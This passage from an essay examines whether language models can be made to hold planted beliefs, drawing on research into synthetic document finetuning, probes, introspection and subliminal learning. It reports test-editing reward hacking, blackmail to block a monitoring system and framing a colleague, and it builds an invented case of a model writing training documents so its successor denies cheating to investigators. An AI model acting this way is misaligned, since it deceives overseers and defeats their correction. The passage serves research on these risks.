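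But every entry began with the diarist's name and a number, and the models were trained on the correct answers for 90% of the diarists. Together with the work on identifiers, the experiment suggests that a model's weights can hold information about separate documents if someone designs the training for it. Someone planting a false claim has no reason to design the training that way, and could just as easily attach false labels.

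### Traces of when a model learned something

Ordinary training leaves some unintended record of the order of a model's training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare a model to a palimpsest, a parchment that was erased and written on again. Later training partly overwrites the effects of earlier training, so a model tends to assign a text a higher probability if the text came late in training.

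They use this to settle a dispute between two developers. Alice suspects that Bob has built his model from hers. She trained hers on texts in a random order and kept a record of that order, so she can calculate

φ = ρ(log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here μ(xᵢ) is the probability that Bob's model gives to Alice's i-th text, tᵢ is that text's position in her training, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is positive when Bob's model tends to give higher probabilities to texts that Alice's model was trained on later. If Bob trained his model independently, it cannot reflect the random order Alice used, so φ should be close to zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that had been finetuned after their original training. For all but six, the correlation with the original order was so strong that an independent model would produce it by chance at most about once in a hundred million times.

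The order therefore survives later finetuning, but only as a tendency across many texts, because the probability of any single text depends far more on how predictable its wording is. Alice also needs her record of the order, which the model does not have. So although she can use the method to find out where a model came from, the model could not use it to find out when it acquired a particular belief.

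In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a trace of training order that a model could in principle use itself. They gave 16,000 famous people meaningless aliases, so that the model could not draw on what it already knew, and divided them into six groups. They finetuned a small Llama model on facts about one group after another. Then they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe distinguished people in the first group from people in the last more than 90% of the time, including people who were not in the probe's own training data. It was less accurate for groups that were close together in time.

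The trace is only roughly a date, because retraining and longer training both change it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on an early group, that group moved to the recent end of the scale, and longer training on a group pushed it in the same direction. They also trained the model for 30 more rounds on all six groups mixed together, and nothing in that training favored keeping them distinct. Afterwards, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their checks suggest that the trace reflects more than differences in the model's confidence about each group.

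The model could also learn to report the trace, but this took extra training. After finetuning on questions about which stage an alias came from, it answered correctly for about 80% of the aliases that those questions had not covered.

Even with such training, a model would often learn little about whether any one belief was planted. Suppose it has 1,000 beliefs, ten of which a developer planted at the end of training, and it can tell late beliefs from early ones 90% of the time. Nine of the planted beliefs will seem late, but so will 99 of the other 990, so a belief that seems late has only about an 8% chance of being planted (9/108). If the model is right only 63% of the time, the chance is 1.7%, barely above the 1% base rate. The trace would be more useful if the developer had planted 100 of the 1,000 beliefs, since at 90% accuracy a belief that seemed late would have a 50% chance of being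 planted. These figures also assume that nobody added anything true at the end, but developers may well use late training to bring a model up to date.

### What an outside examiner can find

*Believe It or Not* used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to test whether a model internally represents planted claims as true. For most subjects, apart from the egregious errors, the probes tended to classify the planted claim as true and the claim it had replaced as false. The model's internal states, as well as its answers, apparently favoured the new claim.

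A stricter test on a smaller Llama model used 20 planted false claims, 20 planted true ones and 20 that had not been planted. For each claim, a probe was trained on the other 59 and then tested on that claim. The planted truths were meant to stop the probe from succeeding merely by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents or from late in training. The probe still identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the model's original data ended and three of the five about events before that.

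So an examiner can usually find a difference unless the claim was plausible to begin with. This does not mean that the model privately doubts the claims the probe detects. When the researchers examined one such probe, they found that it responded partly to signs of a hypothetical scenario and partly to how normal a text seemed. The response to normality may again come from the surprise in the synthetic documents.

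An examiner who also has the original model can compare it with the finetuned one. The researchers ran both versions of a small model on web pages unrelated to the planted claim and took the average difference between their internal states. After training on synthetic documents alone, that difference corresponded to words about the planted subject, and when the researchers amplified it, the finetuned model wrote text resembling the documents. The official's investigators could make a similar comparison if they found an old backup of her diary. She could not make it from her current diary alone, and the finetuned model likewise does not have the original model for comparison.

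### What a model knows about its maker and its training

People know where they were born without remembering it, and a model can know about its origins in much the same way. Chatbots can often name the company that made them. The name may be in the developer's instructions in the context, or the model may have learned it in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model might correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model only because its developers trained it to, without examining itself. He requires a report to be "grounded", meaning that it would have differed if the state it describes had differed. A model trained to name the wrong company would presumably name that company just as readily.

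The same goes for documents that describe the character a developer wants a model to have. A model trained on such a document might be able to summarise it and accurately report that the document helped shape its behaviour. But the model would have learned this in the same way it learns about the training of other models. This information also gives the model no independent way to check a planted claim, because a developer who can plant a claim can also plant an account of where it came from.

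A model's general knowledge can nonetheless conflict with a planted belief. *Believe It or Not* reports that the original Llama model, when asked about events after its training data ended, declined to answer about half the time, saying that they were too recent for it to know about. After SDF had given it beliefs about those events, it still did so 20% of the time. A model in this position could reason that it should have no beliefs about the event, so somebody must have added this one later. The strict probe also could not detect these claims. The date of an event may therefore reveal that a belief about it was added, even when the belief leaves no recognisable mark inside the model. The model would have to be right about when its data ended, though, and it would still not know whether the addition was a falsehood or an honest update.

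Models can also learn about themselves from their own tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that a model finetuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code it wrote was insecure, without any training in describing itself. This resembles the official's knowledge that she is prone to deceiving herself, since the model could infer from such a habit what sort of training it had been through. A planted belief is harder to notice in this way, because the claim that bakers use a 450°F oven is about cakes and gives the model no reason to examine its own behavior.

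### Keeping track within a conversation

Models have better access to what has happened in the current conversation. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a question, and asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. If the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, the model answered "Tokyo" and attributed the answer to the document. If the document was about Canada, it answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to its own knowledge.

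A model stores the results of processing each word so that it doesn't have to process the word again. To find out what these reports depend on, the researchers altered the stored results after the model had answered but before they asked it about the source. Deleting or replacing the stored results for the document didn't change any report. But when they replaced those for the question and answer with results from a run with a different kind of document, every report changed to match that run, even though the question and answer were worded identically. The reports therefore depended on a trace left while the model was answering, not on rereading the document or judging whether the answer sounded like something it knew.

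Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are accurate in general, and other work suggests that their accuracy falls quickly. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six models on pairs of words in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately, the models always recognised the words they had supplied. When asked after a whole list of pairs, they correctly attributed 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed only 38% of their own words, because they tended to credit them to the user.

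Some models can also notice interference with their internal states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models made by his employer, Anthropic, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he added the pattern at the right strength and in the right place. In one case, the pattern came from text in capital letters, and the model reported something related to loudness or shouting.

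In another experiment, he made it look as if the model had answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread". Normally, the model would say this was an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activity before the answer, it would accept the word as what it had meant to say. He had in effect forged evidence of an intention, and the model relied on it as the official relies on her diary.

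In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect an injection after it has stopped. They injected a concept into the early part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed it, and then asked the model whether it had detected an injection. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, against 0.2% when there had been no injection. When they first gave the model a document explaining how such detection might be possible, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The same document made a larger Llama model much less accurate, so the result depends heavily on the model.

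Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also told Qwen, falsely, that somebody had finetuned its weights towards a concept. Qwen detected the injections about as well as it did when the researchers described them correctly. It could apparently tell that a concept had been made prominent, but not how this had been done. The result doesn't show that Qwen would notice real finetuning. An injected pattern disturbs the activity that a model's weights would otherwise produce, whereas finetuning changes the weights, so the new activity becomes normal. That probably makes a belief planted by finetuning much harder to notice than an injected thought.

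### Which parts of the forgetting condition a model meets

The official had to forget the event that planted her belief, and a finetuned model seems to have no such memory. Some models named their planted claims and others reported the stage of their training, but neither ability involves recalling an event. The first group named the claims because the subject was prominent, and the second had learned to detect a trace of how recent the training was.

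The model never had the intention to plant the belief, so it had nothing to forget. It may have learned that developers sometimes plant beliefs in models, but knowledge of this general policy does not identify which of its beliefs are suspect.

The probes suggest that the model stops representing its earlier belief as true, but it does not lose all knowledge of it. A Qwen model that had learned the false baking temperature still acknowledged 350°F in its reasoning, but as common advice from other people, and then chose 450°F. None of these experiments shows whether a model can tell that it used to believe such a claim itself.

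The model also loses some of its ability to recognise that the evidence was bad. Models finetuned on synthetic documents about a subject rated those documents as more realistic than the original Llama model had, and in some cases as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The models became less able to recognise the documents as fake even when shown them, whereas the official only needed to forget that her diary was forged.

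That leaves the link between the belief and its planting, which mattered most in the official's case. A finetuned model does not make this link unprompted, so it meets this part of the condition at first. But it may be able to reconstruct the link if the belief stands out or has an impossible date, especially if somebody asks the right questions. A developer who wants the belief to stay hidden therefore has to do some of the official's work, checking the style of the documents and looking for anything else the model knows that does not fit the belief.

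## What happens when a model is told that a belief was planted

A developer may not need to check the style of every synthetic document to keep a model from working out where its belief came from. The official has to forget her forgery because remembering it would make her stop trusting the diary. But if a model would go on believing a claim after learning that somebody had planted it, the belief doesn't depend on the model's ignorance of its source, so it doesn't matter whether the model meets the forgetting condition.

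Researchers can tell a model that one of its beliefs was planted, which it has no memory of, and measure how the belief changes. *Believe It or Not* describes such experiments on claims planted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The table shows what the researchers told the models, when, and how much this weakened the planted beliefs. Egregious errors are claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

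| What the model was told | When | Effect on the planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| This document is fake and its purpose is to instil a falsehood | During training | Weaker for egregious errors only |
| The same, with the false parts pointed out | During training | Weaker for egregious errors only |
| Pretend that this false description is true | During training, in chats | No belief formed |
| How SDF works | Before training, or while answering | None |
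| You were just finetuned on something false | While answering | Slightly weaker |
| Arguments that the claim is false | While answering | Little, except for some egregious errors |

### Documents labelled as fake

The labelled documents are like a diary with "forgery" written on every page. The researchers began each synthetic document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and that somebody had put it into the training data to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a longer preamble that summarised the invented world and pointed out what was untrue about it. In that version, a document claiming that bakers bake cakes at 450°F would begin by correcting that claim.

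The corrections made surprisingly little difference. They weakened belief in the egregious errors but hardly affected the more plausible claims. The researchers tried a more conspicuous warning, saying the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", and got the same result. They also moved the warning into synthetic chats, in either the user's question or the assistant's answer. It worked slightly better in the question, but again only against egregious errors.

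When the researchers asked the model outright whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily picked out the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. They could not tell whether it failed to use this ability during training or used it and absorbed the claims anyway. Llama readily learned from documents that it rated as machine-written, which is understandable because such documents can be accurate. That explanation does not apply when a document states that its own contents are false.

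How finetuning works probably explains much of this. Each adjustment to the weights makes the next word of the document more probable, and the temperature in the document is still 450°F, despite the sentence at the top. The model could learn 450°F as a figure found in fake documents, or simply as the right temperature. Either would improve its predictions, and training does little to favour the first, more complicated lesson unless the data also include plenty of unlabelled text with the right temperature. Egregious errors conflict much more strongly with what the model already knows, which perhaps makes it easier to learn them as a peculiarity of labelled documents.

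Ian Skurnik and his colleagues found that older adults could remember a claim after three days but forget that it had been labelled false. The trained model also ends up with the claim and without the label, but not necessarily for the same reason. The adults had presumably taken in the label and then forgotten it, whereas the model may never have connected the label with the claim.

### Instructions to pretend

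The researchers did find one way to stop the training from planting a belief. They finetuned a model on synthetic chats that each began with an instruction describing the invented world, calling it false, and telling the model to pretend to the user that it was true. The assistant in these chats did as instructed. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe the claims.

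The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document. It completely stopped the model from believing the egregious errors, and made it much less likely to choose the planted version when comparing full descriptions of the true and invented worlds. But the model still partly believed the more plausible claims, and only the chats prevented belief altogether.

*Believe It or Not* suggests that, because of the pretence, the training changed whatever the model uses for playing a role and left its ordinary truthful answers alone. A simpler explanation is that the model had little to learn. Chat models already follow instructions of this kind, so it would have said most of what was in the chats without finetuning. The explanations are compatible. In both, the instruction accounts for the assistant's words, so the training does not need to change what the model says when the instruction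 is absent.

Pascal's advice to the atheist was also to act as though she believed. She went to church hoping that the practice would change her, and it did. But the model's prompt contained an instruction that fully explained its statements, so the model did not learn to repeat them without the instruction.

Developers already use this effect for another purpose. Models trained by trial and error on programming problems sometimes learn to cheat, for instance by ending the program before the tests can run. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model that learns it can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026) confirmed in *Shallow Beliefs* that a short addition to the prompt during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, can prevent the wider bad behaviour. They told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable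 in this case. It still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to.

What a model learns from a text depends on what comes before it. Saying that the text is false has little effect, but an instruction that gives the model another reason to produce the text can change what it learns a great deal.

### Models that know about the technique

In tests, reading about SDF made no difference to how far models believed claims planted with it. A developer might worry that models will read about the method on the internet and become suspicious. The researchers tested this with a blog post about SDF, after removing its references to the claims they were using. In one version, they finetuned a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post before planting a false claim in the model. In the other, they planted the claim first and put the post in the model's context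 while it answered questions.

The paraphrase version is a weak test because paraphrases of a single text plant a claim less deeply than varied documents do, so the model may have learned to describe SDF without learning to apply the description to itself. Putting the post in the context avoids this problem because the model can read the full text.

Even then, the post said only that developers sometimes plant beliefs. The Credamites similarly know that they sometimes will themselves to believe things, and they reasonably keep nearly all their beliefs. A model that learns about SDF should become slightly less confident in each of its beliefs. The researchers mostly recorded whether an answer fitted the planted claim or the true one, which would not reveal such a small change, so a perfectly careful reasoner might have produced the same result as a model that ignored the post.

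### Challenging the belief in conversation

A model has more reason to doubt itself if somebody tells it it has been deceived. In the most direct test, the researchers began the conversation with "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles instead of what it had been taught. The model believed the planted claims only slightly less than it did under ordinary questioning.

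The warning did not say which belief was false, but the question that followed was a strong hint. Suppose half of all such warnings come just before a question about the planted claim. A model that took this into account would see a 50% chance that its own answer was planted, which is high enough to stop relying on it without other support. Most of the models kept relying on their answers as before.

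They may have had little else to rely on. Telling a model to use common sense helps only if its common sense is still intact, and 40,000 documents had changed what the model found sensible. J. Thomas Cook's young researcher was in a similar position, because her view of the evidence had changed along with her belief.

The other tests gave the model arguments or time to think, without telling it anything specific about planting. In one, researchers asked the model to find what was false in a passage that assumed the planted claim, and it usually failed unless the claim was among the least plausible. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to change the model's mind. The finetuned models often argued back, using supporting details from the synthetic documents.

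We would expect this behavior if the models had taken the documents as evidence. It also shows how much the planter gains from planting a whole story, since someone who had only the bare claim about 450°F would have no way to answer an objection. Similarly, a diary full of consistent entries protects the official better than a single false alibi does.

The egregious errors show that a model can keep the knowledge it needs to reject a claim and still use the claim. One model used the inverse cube law of gravity to work out physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. Because its answer depended on how the question was put, it seems too simple to say that the model either believed the law or did not.

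Asking a model to reason more, or to question its own knowledge, did not consistently weaken planted beliefs either. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more and more rigorously, or to reason as though it had anything from five seconds to a full working day. In another condition, they forced it to continue for a fixed length. They also told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it conflicted with other facts. Beyond about 1,200 tokens (very roughly 900 words), the model only repeated itself.

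The model switched between the planted answer and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched to the true answer when the planted claim was egregious, but to the planted answer when the claim was more plausible. For the more plausible claims, then, further reasoning made the model slightly more likely to end up with the falsehood.

Participants in debriefing experiments also keep part of a belief after hearing that its basis was invented, but the researcher tells them exactly which test result to disregard. The finetuned models were given less specific information in conversation. The labelled documents are a closer parallel because some of them identified the exact falsehood, but the model saw those labels during training and no longer had them in its context when it answered.

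### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

The researchers also tried to plant each claim without training, by writing it into the model's instructions. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive versions and used whichever worked best. Under ordinary conditions the result looked much like SDF. The model used the claim when writing code, drew consequences from it and relied on it in rough estimates. But when the researchers told it to scrutinise its beliefs, or had another model argue with it, it often gave the claim up. Similarly, a model openly told to pretend that a claim was true answered direct questions as if it were, but did badly at keeping up the pretence once the researchers also told it to examine its own reasoning.

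A model that got its belief from the prompt abandons it under pressure, whereas a model that got it from training keeps it. This seems to support the temporal solution, since only the first model can see where its belief came from. But the two methods also differ in their effect on the weights. SDF changes them over tens of thousands of documents, while prompting leaves them and all the old knowledge intact. The labelled documents partly separate these factors. They made the source as obvious as possible during training, and the more plausible beliefs were still about as strong as without the labels.

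A belief can also be hard to change even when its source is visible. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity, although strong evidence or a determined attempt to break its instructions could do so. They thought Gemini was not just being obedient, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen, or to be a much less plausible character, did not have the same effect.

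For comparison, Smith and colleagues used scenarios from the MASK benchmark for lying. In one, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When they told it that it could stop playing a role, it almost always said it was Gemini.

The difference makes sense if knowing the source matters only when the source is a bad one. Developers often tell a model its name in the instructions, so Gemini had no particular reason to distrust them about that. But it had good reason to doubt that it was under the White House. An undercutting defeater has to show that the source is unreliable on the matter in question, and seeing the source does not show this. The official could read her diary and go on trusting it, as long as she did not know it was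 forged.

### Training a model to overlook the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the advantages of both methods. SDF needs a new round of finetuning for every claim. They wanted a single model that would believe whatever claim they wrote inside a special tag in its instructions, so that they could see how it behaved under many different beliefs. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, works as follows:

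1. They had a language model write about ten thousand false claims in 31 subject areas, and then a set of documents for each claim they used that treated it as true.
2. They finetuned a model on the documents, each preceded by its own claim in the tag. The scoring covered only the document, so the model learned to write as if the tagged claim were true.
3. They mixed in documents with true claims, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with the tag empty, irrelevant or missing, so that the model would otherwise behave normally.
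4. They put a new claim in the tag, one the model had never met in training, and asked questions that depended on it.

They counted an answer as showing belief only if it followed the claim and did not mention the tag or the instructions, even in the model's written reasoning. This standard is hard for a model to meet without the training. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B went along with the claim in 30% of its answers, but most of these named the prompt as the source, and only 8% of all its answers accepted the claim without naming the prompt.

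Training raised the belief rate on simple questions about new claims from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points. Variety seems to matter more than repetition, since adding documents about the same claims stopped helping much after about 100 per claim.

The trained model's written reasoning is more revealing than the rates. In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the question was how old the company was. The model began by writing that it remembered this about Apple, then subtracted 1995 from the current year. It described the information as a memory even though the source was in its context. By contrast, Daniel Schacter's patient who claimed to have learned about Henry Fonda's allergy from a newspaper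 had forgotten the real source.

The mistake is also more likely when it is plausible. Claims about events after the model's original training data ended are easy to plant with ordinary SDF. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the trained model was more likely to attribute these claims to the prompt. They explain that the model had no earlier knowledge of the events that it could name as the source. People also rely on plausibility when they work out where a memory came from.

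The models still named the prompt as the source of the claim fairly often, especially when the task was practical, so Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of training by trial and error. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This brought its belief rate close to that of ordinary SDF on some tests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the result is hard to trust because they trained the model on what they were measuring. The reward may have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how strongly it believed the claim.

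For this reason they also examined something the reward did not cover, the model's internal computation. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates the numbers in the middle of a model's computation into the words they most strongly promote, and measured how prominent words such as "false" and "wrong" were. These words were prominent when the original model processed answers that relied on a false claim. In the trained models, they were no more prominent than when a model stated something true. This supports the view that the trained models do not privately reject the claim. But after training, the words were also less prominent when a false statement appeared in the instructions without the tag, so the training may partly have made the models less sensitive to falsehood in general.

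Two results suggest that the beliefs are shallower than those from ordinary SDF. Models with prompt-conditioned beliefs gave in more often when a user objected twice and appealed to authoritative sources. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which learned to follow the tag but could still identify where the claims came from. It acted on the new claims about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without naming the prompt.

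### Why the beliefs survive

Information about where a text came from may not affect what a model learns from it in training. The labelled documents are the best evidence for this, and it fits the earlier finding that attributing a claim to a famous institution or to nobody made no difference. On this view, SDF is more like the atheist's churchgoing than the official's diary. The synthetic documents look like forged evidence, but they work mainly through repetition and consistency, as a habit does, so they can still work when the developer's plan is stated at the top of every page.

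The warnings did weaken the egregious errors, which does not fit this view perfectly. A warning may have some effect during training when the model already has strong grounds for rejecting the claim, but this would still be far from weighing the reliability of a source.

Another possibility is that models can use the information but nothing leads them to. They can identify a fake document when asked, and the original Qwen3-8B usually named the prompt as its source without being asked. *Believe It or Not* suggests that reasoning training has not rewarded models for questioning what they already believe, which would explain why extra reasoning rarely changed an answer. Developers could presumably reward such questioning, and a model trained to ask where its beliefs came from might then discard some of them.

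These two explanations concern different moments, so both could be right. A warning might have no effect during training, and the finished model might also fail to question itself when it answers. But the second explanation doesn't easily explain the result of the direct test, in which the researchers told the model about its training and asked it to set aside what it had been taught. That should have prompted it to use the information. If it still gave the planted answer, it probably had no independent basis for correcting itself.

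Stronger models might do better, but the evidence so far is mixed. Among models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, *Believe It or Not* found that larger ones believed planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, was among the easiest to plant claims in. But these comparisons did not include the warnings, so they don't show whether larger models would ignore them. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to be better at detecting when a claim in the prompt conflicts with their existing knowledge, and their larger Qwen model did keep naming its source. All these models are much weaker than the best ones now in use.

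### Whether the tests measure belief

A more basic doubt is that a model might give the planted answer in every test of belief depth and still not believe the claim in the sense that matters for self-deception. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers often establish a model's belief in one setting and assume, perhaps wrongly, that it carries over to another. The internal evidence doesn't settle the question either, because standard probes also classified claims supplied by a prompt as true, although models often abandoned those claims when challenged.

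Jose and Stastny tested for belief in a new way, by looking at what a model learns next. They asked whether a planted belief that cheating is acceptable would protect a model as inoculation prompting does. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then passed tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and judged its own attempts at cheating more favourably than the original model did.

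They next trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it had to cheat to succeed. Afterwards they measured its behaviour in other situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They combined ten such measures into a score on which higher is worse. Models that had learned to cheat without the planted belief scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those with it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the belief had apparently made their behaviour worse.

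SDF did work in a further experiment, which used about 19,000 documents stating that models that cheat also prefer consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. The original model did not link the two. After training on the documents and the same training in cheating, it gave noticeably more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but has difficulty overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad behaviour that the model had presumably learned in pretraining.

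This reverses the earlier comparison between prompts and training, in which models gave up prompted beliefs under argument but kept planted ones. Here, a sentence in the prompt protected the model while it learned to cheat, and the planted belief did not. So belief depth is probably not a single quantity that SDF supplies and prompting doesn't.

The result is serious, but it may not carry over to a claim about ovens. The belief that reward hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and the experiment needed it to suppress a reaction rather than supply a fact. People can also sincerely believe something without the belief governing everything they have learned. Someone convinced that the spiders in her house are harmless may still flinch at one, and a bad experience may frighten her more than it should. This wouldn't mean she had only been pretending to think them harmless. Jose and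 Stastny also used only one model and one set of problems, and they accept that more training or better documents might have worked.

Another side effect raises doubts about factual claims as well. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including places from novels and substances nobody had heard of. Models finetuned by ordinary SDF on a single false claim had become worse at telling the difference. Some of their firmness under challenge may therefore come from a weaker sense of what is real rather than from conviction about the claim. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Jacobian lens still detected signs of falsehood when those models processed false claims they had not been trained on.

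A model that programs the oven to 450°F, estimates a bakery's repair bills accordingly and defends the figure against objections does most of what a baker who was mistaken about cakes would do, so it would be hard to say what is missing. The experiments with labelled documents show that much of this behaviour can persist even when the model is clearly told during training that the claim is false. They did not test whether such a model would also learn from later experience as a mistaken baker would, and Jose and Stastny's results are a reason not to assume that it would.

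## Whether a model can deceive itself through its own training

The official forged her own diary, but in the experiments on planted beliefs, researchers supplied the documents and the model contributed nothing to them. If this is deception at all, the researchers deceived the model, which isn't paradoxical, because the dynamic paradox arises only when the deceiver is also the victim.

Much of ordinary training is not even deception by another. A developer may train a model on a textbook without knowing that it contains a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which Sam mishears a weather forecast and tells Joan that it will be sunny. Joan is deceived only in the weak sense of being mistaken. Deflationists build their account of self-deception on this weak sense, but they also require a motivated bias, which is hard to find in training. The algorithm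 adjusts the weights to fit whatever text the developer supplies, and the model can't skim the unwelcome parts.

### What a true case would need

For a model to deceive itself as the official did, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The model takes some claim to be false.
2. It intends a later version of itself to believe the claim.
3. It can influence the data on which the developer trains that version.
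4. The later version counts as the same agent.
5. The later version has lost the link between its belief and the plan.

The behavioural sense of "believes" extends fairly naturally to "intends". In this sense, a model intends a result if it states the aim in its written reasoning, takes steps towards it, and tries something else when those steps fail. A sceptic may still refuse to apply the words in the first two conditions to a model. On that view, a model cannot deceive itself, because it cannot intend to plant a belief.

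The third condition is the easiest to meet. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models already write synthetic training data, filter text for pretraining and judge other models' answers. There is also some evidence of how a model might use such influence. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained models to identify with something that can exist in several places at once, such as their weights or their goal. When these models controlled a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. None of this involved false beliefs, but a model that shapes its successor for one purpose could presumably do so for another.

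The fifth condition is stricter than it has to be, since the atheist kept her belief without meeting it. But a plan like the official's depends on the condition.

### A model that prepares its own update

Suppose a company uses a model to write training documents for the model's next update. The model is told to write several thousand documents about the company's products, including itself. Its context also includes a log from March showing that it passed some programming tests by editing the tests. In its written reasoning, it notes that investigators will question the next version, which would have to admit the editing or lie about it unless it believed it had passed honestly. So the model writes documents in which it passed honestly.

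The company checks the documents for style, removes the written reasoning and finetunes the model on the rest. A month later, an investigator asks the new version whether it cheated in March, and it says it did not. This invented case shows where each piece of information goes.

| Where information is kept | During the session | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The session's text | The March log, the plan and the documents | Absent from new conversations |
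| The weights | Nothing about March or the plan | The claim that the model passed honestly |
| Notes saved between conversations | Perhaps a note about the work | Back in the context, if the product reloads them |
| The company's records | The log, and the documents as they arrive | The documents, and perhaps the whole session |

The old version's plan and its knowledge that it had cheated were in its context, and the model lost both when the session ended. A new conversation would have lacked them even without the company's update, so in this case training produced the belief but didn't cause the forgetting.

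The planter's claim was also easier to plant because the old weights contained nothing about March, assuming nobody had trained the model on those sessions. The update therefore had no earlier belief to overcome.

Instead of using training, the model could have left a false note for a later conversation to read and trust, which would be even closer to the forged diary. But models often abandon a belief from the prompt when somebody argues with them, and keep one from training. A model that plants a false belief and expects an investigator therefore has some reason to prefer training.

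### Why the plan may survive

The case depends on the company removing the written reasoning, which developers don't always do. Hao and Ho, for instance, had each model write out reasoning for its own training examples and kept it in, because training with the reasoning left blank damages a model's ability to reason. If the company had kept the reasoning too, each adjustment to the weights would also have made the sentences of the plan more probable, as if the official had copied her plan into the diary.

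The new version might learn from such text that somebody edited the tests and that the documents deny it, though a single plan among thousands of documents that deny the cheating might have little effect. Or it might learn the habit of writing something reassuring when the record is embarrassing, and this habit would grow stronger if similar reasoning appeared in many sessions. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's reasoning about its own training can persist through that training.

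Even if the plan survived, the new version might still hold the belief, since models came to believe plausible claims even from documents labeled as fake. But it could then connect its belief with the planting, so its case would be more like the atheist's than the official's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even after the reasoning is removed, the documents may still carry traces of the planter. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and again in *Nature* in 2026, that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and finetuned a "student" on the rest. The student began as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. When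 asked for its favourite animal after the finetuning, it often named the owl.

The documents about March are prose, which leaves more room for such leaks. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the traits a student acquires depend on both the prompts used to generate its synthetic training data and the model that wrote the data. In experiments that Feng and colleagues discuss, teachers answered ordinary instructions and filters removed every answer that seemed to favour the chosen person, country or religion, but students still acquired the preference. Other researchers think the remaining answers kept faint traces of the preference, which people and models can often find by reading closely.

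How much passes from teacher to student depends on the circumstances, and a shared starting point helps most. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, and found no transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between different models, but it was usually weak. They worked mainly with very small models and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had started from different random weights and seen their data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points.

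Successive versions of one model are therefore a favourable case. Tang and colleagues also tested snapshots of a model from different stages of pretraining. Some earlier snapshots passed a preference to later ones more strongly than to copies of themselves.

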